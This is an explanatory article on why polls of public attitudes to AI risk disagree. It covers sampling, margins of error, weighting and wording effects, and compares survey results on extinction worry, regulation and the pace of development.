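# Why surveys of public attitudes to AI risk give inconsistent results, and how to fix them

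## How polls and survey experiments about AI risk work

Surveys of public attitudes to AI risk measure what non-experts think and feel about the dangers of artificial intelligence, which range from lost jobs and fraud to AI systems escaping human control and threatening human survival. Most are polls, in which an organisation asks a sample of people the same questions and reports the percentage giving each answer. Others are experiments, in which researchers show randomly chosen groups different questions, scenarios or messages and compare their answers. Published results often appear to disagree, and judging whether they really do requires some knowledge of how they were produced.

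Polling institutes such as Pew Research Center and Gallup ask about AI alongside other topics, as do university centres, newsrooms and government bodies such as Britain's Office for National Statistics. Market research firms and consultancies also publish surveys, and campaign groups commission them. For example, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of the field, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) describe how developers use such findings to make product decisions, advocates to argue for causes, lawmakers to draft rules and journalists to inform coverage. They also warn that a sponsor's interests can affect which results it publishes, but their evidence for this comes from medical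 research, so it can't show how large the effect is in AI polling. Some companies and political groups keep their polling private, so the published polls are only some of those conducted.

### The steps of a poll

A poll starts with a population, the group whose opinion the pollster wants to know. Pew Research Center (2026) polled 3,488 American adults in June 2026, while a Fox News poll on AI surveyed registered voters, a narrower group. The choice of country can reverse the result. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism about AI outweighed concern overall in Gallup's survey of 37 countries. More adults had positive than negative feelings in 34 of the 37, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026).

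Next the pollster needs a sample frame, the list or pool from which the survey draws its respondents. Fox News used a national voter file. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026), the technical note to a July poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, describes a more laborious method. NORC picks households at random from a national frame, so that each has a known chance of selection, and contacts them by post, email, telephone and in person. Those who join form a probability panel, which NORC can survey repeatedly. A cheaper alternative is an opt-in panel, which anyone can join, usually for small payments.

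Pollsters then write the question and its answer options. Pew asked how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel overall, and let them answer more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It rotated the order of the first two because an option's position can affect how many people pick it. The result was 52% more concerned, 9% more excited and 37% equally both. Without the middle answer, that 37% would have had to choose a side or skip the question. In the same survey, Pew asked whether AI will lead to more or fewer jobs and included a "not sure" option, which 14% chose. Only 1% gave no answer to the question about feelings, which had no "not sure" option. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, notes that answers can shift substantially with wording and options like these.

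Pollsters choose a mode, the channel through which people respond. Fox News interviewed 116 people on landlines and 635 on cellphones, and another 250 answered online after receiving a text message. The dates of a poll also matter, because news about AI can change public opinion.

The people who respond to a poll rarely match the population, so pollsters weight the answers, counting some respondents more than others until the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. Suppose graduates make up 50% of a sample and 35% of the population. Each graduate gets a weight of 35/50, or 0.7, and everyone else gets 65/50, or 1.3. If 60% of the graduates and 40% of the others say that AI worries them, the raw figure is 50% and the weighted one is 47%. Weighting corrects only for the traits the pollster includes. Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling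 in 2024* (2024) calls adjustment on a few traits such as age, race and gender insufficient, and Pew's own polls typically use twelve.

The last step is to report the results. Pew recommends disclosing the sponsor, the firm that collected the data, how it found respondents, the survey mode, the dates, the sample size, the exact wording and the weighting. Even with these details, a summary can mislead readers if it omits an answer category. In a British government survey cited by Dreksler and colleagues, 28% saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14% saw more benefits than risks, and 43% thought the two were equal. If a summary left out the last group, readers could conclude that most people were pessimistic.

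### The margin of error

Even a flawless poll interviews only some of the population, so its percentages would move a little each time somebody repeated it. The margin of error is the range within which chance alone would put most repeats of the same random sample, where "most" by convention means 95 in 100. For a simple random sample the formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

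Here p is the share of people giving an answer, written as a decimal, and n is the number of respondents. The variance of a single yes-or-no answer is p × (1 − p). Dividing by n gives the variance of the average, and the square root of that is the typical distance between the poll result and the truth. In a bell curve, 95% of results fall within 1.96 times that distance of the center, so the formula multiplies by 1.96. With 1,000 people and a 50% answer, p × (1 − p) is 0.25, the square root of 0.25 / 1,000 is about 0.0158, and 1.96 times that is 0.031, or about 3 percentage points. A reported 50% is therefore consistent with any true figure from roughly 47% to 53%.

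Pollsters usually quote the margin of error for a 50% answer because it is the widest. For a 9% answer from the same 1,000 people, the margin is under 2 points. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, halving it takes four times as many respondents. The quoted margin applies only to the whole sample. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), gives a margin of 6.9 points for a subgroup of 200 within a poll of 1,000.

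Comparisons need even wider margins of error. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* puts the margin for the gap between two answers in one poll at about twice the margin for either answer, because when chance pushes one share up it tends to push the other down. The margin is also wider for a change between polls. Pew's "more concerned" share rose from 50% in June 2025 to 52% in June 2026. The 2026 poll had a margin of 1.8 points. If the 2025 poll had about the same, the margin for the change is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points, so the rise could be noise. The jump from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023 is too large to be noise.

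Weighting also widens the margin of error, because a sample in which some people count more than others carries less information than its size suggests. The factor by which weighting increases the variance is called the design effect. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 American adults, had a design effect of 1.68. The simple formula gives a margin of 2.7 points for 1,330 people, and multiplying by the square root of 1.68 raises it to about 3.5. The survey was therefore about as precise as one with 790 unweighted respondents. Not every pollster shows this adjustment. Bryson Gillette weighted its sample of 2,000 but reported a margin of 2.2 points, which is what the simple formula gives without adjusting for weighting.

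The margin of error formula assumes random selection, so AAPOR says the margin does not apply to opt-in polls. Some of these polls report a "credibility interval" instead, which looks the same but rests on modelling assumptions that may be hard to check. In any poll, the margin covers only chance in sampling. It leaves out errors from people missing from the sampling frame, people who decline to take part, and people who misunderstand the question or misreport their views.

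The error that a poll's margin leaves out is easiest to see in elections, where polls can be checked against the vote count. Pew's guide to election polling puts the average total error at about twice what the margin implies. Gigafact's *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error* cites an analysis of 4,221 late-campaign polls in which the historical margin was 6 or 7 points instead of the usual 3. These figures are at best a rough guide to the error in polls about AI, partly because election pollsters must also guess who will vote, which adds error that attitude polls don't have. There is also no vote count to show what share of the public was really worried about AI at a given time.

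### Total survey error

Survey researchers use a framework called total survey error to track what can go wrong in a survey. *The total survey error framework*, a chapter in the textbook *Bit by Bit*, divides the problems into representation, which concerns whom the survey reaches, and measurement, which concerns what researchers learn from those people.

Representation can fail in three ways. The sampling frame may omit part of the population, as when an online poll cannot include people without internet access. The sample may be unusual by chance, which is the error that the margin of error describes. Or the people who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse, for instance if people who already follow AI news are more willing to finish a questionnaire about it. Measurement fails when wording, answer options, question order, the presence of an interviewer or confusion makes the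 recorded answer differ from what the person thinks. Tom Smith's more detailed breakdown of total survey error adds sources that readers of polls seldom consider, including data entry, coding and "auspice", the name under which the survey is sent out.

Survey errors can also be divided into variance, the scatter between repeats of the same survey, and bias, a consistent lean in one direction. They are usually combined as bias² + variance. Sample size is a poor guide to quality because a larger sample reduces the variance but not the bias. For example, if a poll of 1,000 people uses wording that inflates worry by 5 points, its chance error is typically 1.6 points and its total error is √(5² + 1.6²), or about 5.2 points. With 10,000 people, the chance error falls to 0.5 points, but the total error only falls to about 5.0.

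Groves and Lyberg (2010) observe in *Total survey error* that estimating the separate components of survey error is burdensome and that most surveys do not attempt it. Bias is also harder to define for opinions than for physical facts. A person has a height whether or not anyone asks about it, so "bias" in a survey of heights has a clear meaning. It is less clear that everyone has a true level of worry about AI against which to measure bias.

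### Polls compared with experiments

A descriptive poll estimates how common an opinion is, and Pew's 52% is one such estimate. A survey experiment estimates how much people's answers change when researchers vary something. They assign respondents to groups at random, so the groups are alike on average in everything else, and any gap in their answers larger than chance would produce comes from what the researchers varied. Survey experiments on AI commonly use three designs.

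A split-ballot experiment randomly gives respondents different versions of a question. *General attitudes toward AI* reports on a 2018 survey of Americans by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The survey asked whether a technology requires careful management, randomly naming the technology as "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots". More than eight in ten respondents agreed, and the differences between the versions were not statistically significant.

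In a vignette experiment, researchers ask everyone the same question about a short scenario, or vignette, but randomly vary its details. For example, they might describe an AI agent that orders medicines for a hospital, vary whether a pharmacist must approve each order, and ask how acceptable the arrangement is. Researchers often vary several details at once, which lets them estimate how much each one affects people's judgments.

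In a message experiment, everyone answers the same question about the same thing, but researchers vary what people see beforehand. One group might read a scientist's warning that AI could cause human extinction, while a control group reads about something unrelated. Both groups then say how worried they are.

Splitting a sample for an experiment makes the estimates less precise. With 1,000 people in two groups of 500, each group's margin of error grows to 4.4 points, and the margin for the difference between the groups is about 6.2. A wording effect of 4 points, large enough to change a headline, would often go undetected. A finding of "no difference" therefore only puts an upper limit on the likely size of the effect, and that limit can be large.

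### What the questions measure

A construct is what a question is meant to measure. Worry and trust are constructs, which researchers can't observe directly and so infer from answers. Polls on AI risk measure at least five constructs, and headline writers tend to call them all "concern". Together, two American polls from 2026 include an example of each. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed adults and was published on September 30. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between May 29 and June 3.

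| Construct | What respondents judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | How much a danger troubles them | Quinnipiac University Poll: 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival |
| Perceived likelihood | How probable an outcome is | Jain: 27% think it likely that AI will cause human extinction |
| Importance | How the issue ranks against others | Jain: 6% name AI among their top two issues |
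| Balance of good and harm | Whether AI helps more than it hurts | Quinnipiac University Poll: 53% expect more harm than good in their daily lives, 34% more good than harm |
| Policy support | Whether they back a measure | Quinnipiac University Poll: 86% support independent safety standards for AI companies, even if development slows |

One person can give all of these answers without contradiction. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 2% may reasonably call it unlikely and still be very concerned, because everyone would die if it happened. The same person may rank housing costs above AI when asked about political priorities, and may support safety standards for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as preventing fraud.

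Ranking AI as an important issue is also not just a sign of greater fear. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and 25% thought it likely but did not put AI in their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two, out of the 6% who ranked AI that high. Allowing for rounding, most of the voters who gave AI priority did not think it likely to end humanity.

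Support for AI regulation depends heavily on which policy a poll asks about. Quinnipiac also asked what American AI companies should do about the pace of development, and 30% chose to stop work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, far fewer than the 86% who wanted safety standards. A writer could quote either figure as "support for regulation".

Time horizons cause similar problems when surveys measure perceived likelihood. In GovAI's 2018 survey, respondents rated 15 global risks by how likely each was within ten years and how severe its impact would be. They rated harm from AI among the less likely and less severe risks. Yet 12% of respondents expected machines of high general ability to have an "extremely bad" effect, possibly human extinction. GovAI suggests that people may have thought that danger was more than ten years away.

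## Findings about AI risk that appear to conflict

Two polls contradict each other only if they should have produced the same number, which depends on whether they match in construct, population, date and answer options. If all four match and the gap exceeds the margin of error for a difference between two polls, the conflict is real and must come from the pollsters' methods. If any of the four differs, both figures may be right. That difference may not be what caused the gap, though, because polls with different answer options usually differ in other ways too, such as how they recruited people.

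Hardly any two polls match perfectly, so the test requires judging which mismatches are large enough to matter. This section applies it to four topics where published figures look hard to reconcile: whether AI is good or bad overall, whether it threatens humanity, whether government should regulate it, and whether it is developing too fast.

### Whether AI is good or bad overall

Americans' answers to Pew's question put concern ahead of excitement by 50% to 10% in 2025 and by 52% to 9% in 2026. Other surveys from 2026 seem milder. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), more people agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person than agreed it would make life worse. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports more pessimists than optimists, but by a smaller ratio than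 Pew's. YouGov (2026) let respondents pick as many words as they liked to describe their feelings, and fewer than half picked "concerned".

| Poll | Dates and sample | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 22–28, 2026; 3,488 adults | How "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel | 9% more excited, 52% more concerned, 37% equally both |
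| Quinnipiac University Poll | March 19–23, 2026; 1,397 adults | "How excited are you about AI" and, separately, "How concerned are you about AI" | 35% very or somewhat excited; 80% very or somewhat concerned |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Same poll | Whether AI will do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives | 34% more good, 55% more harm |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February 17–March 20, 2026; 1,330 adult citizens | AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years | 17% positive, 42% negative, 32% equally both |
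| YouGov | March 31–April 2, 2026; 1,099 adult citizens | "how you feel about advances in artificial intelligence (AI)", choosing any number of words | 54% cautious, 47% concerned, 38% skeptical |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | 2026; Americans | Separate statements about using AI in science and technology | 45.4% agree life will be better, 34.9% agree it will be worse |

Pew found that 9% of respondents were more excited than concerned about AI, while Quinnipiac found that 35% were excited. Both results can be true of the same public. Quinnipiac asked about excitement and concern separately, so one person could report both. Only 20% of its respondents were unconcerned or gave no answer, which means that at least 15% were both excited and concerned. Pew asked which feeling was stronger, with "equally" as an option, so many people who felt both would fall outside its 9%.

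In Quinnipiac's poll, 80% of respondents said they were "concerned" about AI, compared with 47% in YouGov's, which began eight days after Quinnipiac's ended. The polls covered nearly the same population but offered different answer options. Quinnipiac's 80% includes 42% who were only "somewhat concerned", while a mildly uneasy person could tick "cautious" on YouGov's list and leave "concerned" blank.

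Annenberg's and Quinnipiac's surveys overlapped by two days in March. About a third of Annenberg's respondents chose a middle answer, and Quinnipiac reported no such answer. Even among people who took a side, 71% were negative in Annenberg's survey and 62% in Quinnipiac's. But Annenberg asked about the whole country over ten years, while Quinnipiac asked about respondents' own daily lives, and answers vary widely by subject. In Quinnipiac's poll, 64% expected more harm than good in education, while opinion on health care split 45% to 43%. In Annenberg's, 57% expected a positive impact on medical research and 5% on relations between the United States and China.

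The Wisconsin result fits this pattern, since its statements were about science and technology, close to the area where Annenberg found the most hope. Of its respondents, 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% that it would have valuable ones, so at least 21% agreed with both. Pew and Wisconsin measured different constructs with different answer options, and their results don't conflict.

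Gallup and Quinnipiac polls differ on how many Americans think AI does more harm than good. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a 2026 survey by Bentley University and Gallup in which nearly four in ten adults held this view, up from 31% a year earlier. Quinnipiac found 44% in April 2025 and 55% in March 2026. Quinnipiac asked specifically about daily life, but both surveys asked people to weigh good against harm. The gap was 13 points in the first year and about 15 in the second, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Both organisations found that negative views increased. Gallup (2026) describes two years of improving attitudes before the reversal, and Pew's "more concerned" share followed a similar pattern (52%, 51%, 50%, then 52%), though each of those changes is small enough to be noise.

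### Whether AI threatens humanity

Quinnipiac found that 73% of adults were concerned about human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. The finding most often cited on the other side is an older estimate by Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, that 72% of American adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives.

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities recruited 2,523 people from Prolific, an opt-in panel, and kept the 2,444 who consented, answered the questions and passed its attention checks. It then estimated the population's answers using multilevel regression and poststratification, which models how answers vary with traits such as age, education and party, then weights the predictions to match the population's mix of those traits. It wrote its questions partly in response to a YouGov poll in which 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned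 that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities pointed out that "concerned" could mean at least three things: that the respondent thinks the outcome is probable, thinks it would be terrible, or feels anxious about it. It therefore asked about daily worry and likelihood in separate questions.

More recent polls have also asked about likelihood. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which about two-thirds of adults saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The title describes most Americans as terrified, but the poll question was about likelihood, not fear.

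| Poll | Dates and sample | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published September 30, 2026; adults | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico, reported by Landymore | September 2026; over 2,000 adults | The chance that AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds "moderate" or higher, including 17% "almost certain"; 22% very small or none |
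| Jain | May 29–June 3, 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% likely |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023; 2,444 adults | How much they worry, in daily life, about AI's negative effects | 72% little or not at all |
| Rethink Priorities | Same survey | The likelihood that AI causes human extinction | At least moderately likely: 9% within 10 years, 22% within 50 |

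Quinnipiac's 73% and Rethink Priorities' 72% don't conflict, because they measure different things and are more than three years apart. In Rethink Priorities' data, daily worry seems to have little to do with extinction. Respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good were much more worried, and that expectation was more strongly related to worry than belief in extinction was. Rethink Priorities suggested that losing a job may be easier to imagine than the end of humanity.

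The difference between general and personal concern persisted in 2026. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 80% of adults were concerned about AI and 70% expected it to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Annenberg's figure for workers was higher, with 41% worried about losing their job or having their hours cut. Reduced hours are a milder outcome than obsolescence, and more people can expect them.

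The two likelihood figures from 2026, 27% and about 66%, probably differ mainly because the polls offered different answer options. Both polls measured the same construct, and registered voters are not very different from adults. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% might well call it "moderate" but would hardly call it "likely". The 27% who said "likely" in The Argument's poll also falls between the 17% in Politico's poll who were "almost certain" and the two-thirds who chose "moderate" or above, as expected if the two scales divide the same range of opinion at different points. The date may also have mattered. Landymore notes that Politico's poll came just after a researcher had quit the AI company Anthropic with a public warning and its chief executive had called for a slowdown.

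Belief in the danger has plausibly risen, but comparing Politico's two-thirds with the 22% in Rethink Priorities' 50-year question exaggerates the rise by making it look threefold. The YouGov poll that Rethink Priorities was following up gave no time limit, and 44% of its respondents called extinction by AI very or somewhat likely. Compared with that poll, the rise is about 22 points instead of 44.

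Questions that make people choose between dangers produce the lowest figures for concern about AI. Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, and 4% chose AI, against 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic. That format doesn't count people who rank AI second. When YouGov (2025) let people choose up to three causes, 55% included nuclear war and 26% a pandemic. The polls are two years apart, but the tripling for pandemics is more likely to come from the extra choices than from a change in opinion.

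Surveys also appear to conflict on the source of the danger. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Later that month, Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents while 52% chose humans using AI to do harm. Many of the 52% may worry about both, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

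### Whether government should regulate AI

Support for regulating AI ranged from 55% to 82% in three American polls taken within about five months of one another. Harris-MITRE found 82% in favour of government regulation in general. Monmouth University asked about a federal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines and medical devices, and found 55% in favour. Rethink Priorities, which reported both earlier figures alongside its own, asked nearly the same question as Monmouth and estimated 70%.

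| Poll | Dates and sample | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris-MITRE, cited by Rethink Priorities | November 2022; 2,050 adults | Government regulation of AI | 82% support |
| Monmouth University, cited by Rethink Priorities | January 2023; 805 adults | A federal agency "similar to how the FDA regulates the approval of drugs and ..." | 55% favour, 41% oppose |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023; 2,444 adults | An agency like the FDA | 70% yes, 21% no, 9% don't know |
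| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February 17–March 20, 2026; 1,330 adult citizens | How much the government has done to regulate AI | 65% too little, 26% about right, 8% too much |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | March 19–23, 2026; 1,397 adults | Whether the government is doing enough to regulate AI | 74% not enough, 13% enough, 13% no opinion |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published September 30, 2026; adults | Requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if development slows | 86% support, 9% oppose |

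The 82% and the 55% are compatible, because a person can want rules without wanting a new federal agency. Monmouth's 55% and Rethink Priorities' 70% do conflict, since both polls measure the same construct in the same population with nearly the same answer options. The simple formula gives a margin of error of about 3.5 points for Monmouth's sample and 2 for Rethink Priorities', though the second is only a rough guide because Prolific is an opt-in panel. A difference of more than about 4 points is therefore unlikely to be chance, and the gap is 15 points. The one unresolved difference is the date, because many technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI research between the two polls.

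These two polls disagreed even more about AI in general. Monmouth found that 9% expected more good than harm, 41% more harm and 46% equal amounts. Rethink Priorities estimated 48%, 31% and 19%, which it called its largest departure from earlier polls. It used a finer scale of answers, and Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made respondents imagine something more frightening. These differences could explain much of the gap, but the polls were only about three months apart and gave opposite overall results.

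A friendlier attitude to technology among Prolific's users cannot by itself explain both gaps. Rethink Priorities' Prolific respondents were more hopeful about AI than Monmouth's and also more in favour of regulating it. But Rethink Priorities found that people who expected more good than harm from AI were more likely to oppose an FDA-style agency, so a friendlier attitude alone should have made its respondents less keen on regulation.

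Of the 2026 polls, Annenberg's and Quinnipiac's are the closest match, with 65% and 74% in favor of more regulation. The margin of error for the difference is about 4.8 points, so the 9-point gap is probably not due to chance. Annenberg offered "about the right amount" and "too much" as separate answers, while Quinnipiac combined them into one. Quinnipiac's figure would still be 74% if everyone without an opinion had chosen "enough". The disagreement is real but modest, and both polls show a clear majority for more regulation.

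Surveys find more support for AI regulation when they ask about propositions that are easier to agree with. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), compiled by the advocacy group Public Citizen, cites a 2025 Gallup survey in which 97% agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules, and 80% wanted the government to maintain rules even if AI developed more slowly. The 80% figure measures a similar attitude to Quinnipiac's 86%. Support was lower for a more demanding proposition in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), where 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted AI "strictly regulated".

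Two other results can look like evidence against public support for regulation. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), only 5% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, and 67% had not too much or none. But people can doubt the government's competence and still want rules. The Argument found that 6% of voters place AI among their top two issues, while in a Fox News poll in May 2026, 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. The two polls match almost exactly in population and date, but they measure different things, because voters can call any number of issues urgent and can name only two as their top issues.

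### Whether AI is developing too fast

Three polls published within three weeks of each other in September 2026 covered the pace of AI development. CBS News reported its results under the headline that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the AP-NORC poll, which asked people to describe the present, whereas Quinnipiac gave people four courses of action for American AI companies and asked for a recommendation.

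Pollsters have asked the descriptive question often enough to show what happens when polls match. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives results from February, and Fox News asked registered voters about the use of AI early in the year. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) gives the full breakdown of answers to AP-NORC's poll.

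| Poll | Dates and sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labow (AP-NORC) | September 24–28, 2026; 2,140 adults | 64% | 27% | 8% | No figure reported |
| Pew Research Center | February 17–23, 2026; adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Fox News | Early 2026; registered voters | 6 in 10 | 3 in 10 | 6% | No figure reported |

The "too fast" figures agree to within a few points across three organisations, two populations and seven months. The exception is an Economist/YouGov poll from May, reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), which found 71%. Pew's "not sure" option seems to have drawn respondents mostly from the other two columns, which are 14 points higher in AP-NORC's poll.

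Polls disagree about what to do. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop. In Politico's poll, taken the same month, 48% said that AI was advanced enough to justify a pause. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that more than two-thirds of over 1,300 likely voters polled by Data for Progress agreed with a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) reports that just under two-thirds of adults support an immediate pause until AI is proven safe.

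Most of this spread comes from the answer options. Quinnipiac let respondents choose "slow down" instead of "stop", and the largest group did. Politico's report describes a choice between pausing and continuing. If Quinnipiac had removed "slow down", its result would have matched Politico's 48% if about four in ten of the people who chose that option had moved to "stop", which is easy to believe. Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey included a neutral answer, which 20% chose, and 51% supported a pause, somewhat below the 58–61% in YouGov's differently worded versions.

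A question that asks people to choose between caution and speed gives a more lopsided result. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China. The two in ten figure is compatible with AP-NORC's finding that 8% think AI is developing too slowly, because a voter can be content with the present speed and still put competition with China first.

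## The case that question wording produces the differences

Many apparent conflicts between AI polls shrink once their answer options are compared, so wording is the obvious first explanation. The best evidence for it comes from split-ballot experiments. In an early one, reported in *Experiments in Wording Questions*, Rugg (1941) found that 46% of Americans thought the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, while 62% of a comparable sample thought it should not allow them. Both wordings describe the same policy, but the results differed by 16 points. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and again found a large gap, as they report in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981).

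In *Response Strategies for Coping with the Cognitive Demands of Attitude Measures in Surveys* (1991), the psychologist Jon Krosnick suggests why wording might change answers. To answer well, a person has to work out what the question means, search memory for relevant facts and feelings, combine them into a judgement and match it to one of the options. People who find this tiring take shortcuts, which Krosnick calls satisficing. Some choose the first option that seems good enough. Others don't search their memory and just agree with the statement, pick the middle answer or say they don't know. Krosnick expects more satisficing when questions are hard and people have little motivation to think about them. Few people have had reason to estimate the chance that software escapes human control, so wording should matter more in polls about AI than in polls about familiar subjects such as taxes.

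Wording cannot explain all the differences between polls. Monmouth and Rethink Priorities asked nearly the same question about an FDA-style agency and got results 15 points apart. Pollsters have run few split-ballot tests on AI questions, and most of the evidence that wording matters on this topic comes from comparing polls that also differ in other ways. The split-ballot tests so far have found modest effects. Swapping "AI" for "robots" made no significant difference in GovAI's 2018 survey, and YouGov's 2023 versions of a question about pausing AI got answers within three points of one another.

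### Agreeing with statements

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Schuman and Presser asked one random group whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and asked another group about the reverse. About 60% agreed with the first statement and about 57% with the second. Those shares add up to 117%, so roughly 17% of people would have agreed with both versions. Respondents who had to pick one cause split fairly evenly.

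A simple model shows when acquiescence matters. Suppose a share *a* of respondents agree with anything, everyone else answers sincerely, and a share *b* of the public really holds the belief. Then:

recorded agreement = b + a × (1 − b)

The inflation is *a* × (1 − *b*), so it is largest for rare beliefs. If *a* is 17%, a belief that 20% of people hold appears to be held by about 34%, while one that 80% hold appears to be held by about 83%.

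In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, Hill and Roberts (2023) randomly gave people opposite versions of yes-or-no questions. They found that acquiescence could raise the apparent prevalence of some conspiracy beliefs by more than 50%, enough to turn a true 20% into 30%. In 2025, they corrected a coding error in their education data, after which people with postgraduate degrees seemed to be the most prone to acquiescence, a puzzling result. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* reports two attempts to repeat it. The result reappeared on the original survey platform but not on a better panel, so it was probably an artefact of inattentive and fraudulent respondents, whom attention checks did not fully remove. The size of a wording effect can therefore depend on who takes the survey.

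Despite such findings, political scientists frequently overlook acquiescence, according to *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity*. Researchers still use the agree-disagree format in surveys about AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people how far they agreed or disagreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation. Its question about risk avoided the problem because people placed AI on a scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk" and had no statement to agree with.

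Acquiescence is unlikely to have created the large majorities for AI rules, because it can't do much to inflate a belief that most people already hold. In August 2026, Rutgers University found that fewer than 6% of Americans disagreed with any of several proposed AI requirements, such as making schools disclose when AI evaluates students. When asked to choose, 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. Under the model, acquiescence of 17% would reduce real opposition of about 7% to 6%. Most of the difference between 6% and 25% must have other causes, probably that strict regulation is a more demanding proposal than disclosure and that people were offered a respectable alternative.

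Acquiescence can distort results more when the question is about extinction. If 10% of people believed that AI will end humanity, an agree/disagree question with the same level of acquiescence would show about 25% agreeing.

### Middle answers

In Schuman and Presser's experiments, offering an explicit middle answer typically raised the share who gave it by 10 to 20 percentage points, and sometimes by much more. The balance between the two sides barely changed among people who still chose a side.

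Pew's regular question on AI in daily life has a prominent middle answer, "Equally concerned and excited." The questionnaire from Pew Research Center (2025) always lists it last and has telephone interviewers read it aloud. In 2026, 37% chose it. If Pew removed the option and Schuman and Presser's pattern held, those people would split between "more concerned" and "more excited" in the same proportions as everyone else, about 85 to 15. The "more concerned" share would then rise from 52% to about 84% without anybody changing their mind.

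The pattern may not hold for AI, though. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a slide deck from Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, includes two questions about optimism and credits both to the same online surveys in January. One asked about AI's long-term impact on society as a whole, and 18% were optimistic, 39% pessimistic and 29% not sure. The other asked whether people were optimistic or pessimistic about the future development of AI, and 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. Among people who took a side, 32% were optimistic on the first question and 52% on the second.

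An extra answer option that drew equally from both sides could not have reversed the lead. Perhaps mild optimists are more willing than pessimists to say they are unsure. Or perhaps "society as a whole" makes people think of jobs and politics, while "development" makes them think of technical progress. Blue Rose did not report whether it assigned the two versions at random, so the slides are not enough to tell which explanation is right. In the same week, the firm could have published either a two-to-one majority for pessimism or a narrow lead for optimism, depending on the version it used.

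### Earlier questions

People's answers to one question affect how they answer the next. In 1948, Hyman and Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should admit Communist reporters and let them send home the news as they saw it. The share who said yes was 36% when this question came first and 73% when it followed a question about whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. Many people who had claimed the right for American reporters felt obliged to extend it to Communist ones. Schuman and Presser repeated the test in 1980 and still found a gap of about 20 points.

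Many AI surveys ask about dangers before remedies. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* lists questions on whether AI is a risk, how unpredictable its consequences are, and whether it requires regulation, in that order. Someone who has just called AI risky and unpredictable may feel they have to support regulation to be consistent. If every respondent answered in that order, researchers could not detect this effect, because they would have no group that answered in a different order for comparison.

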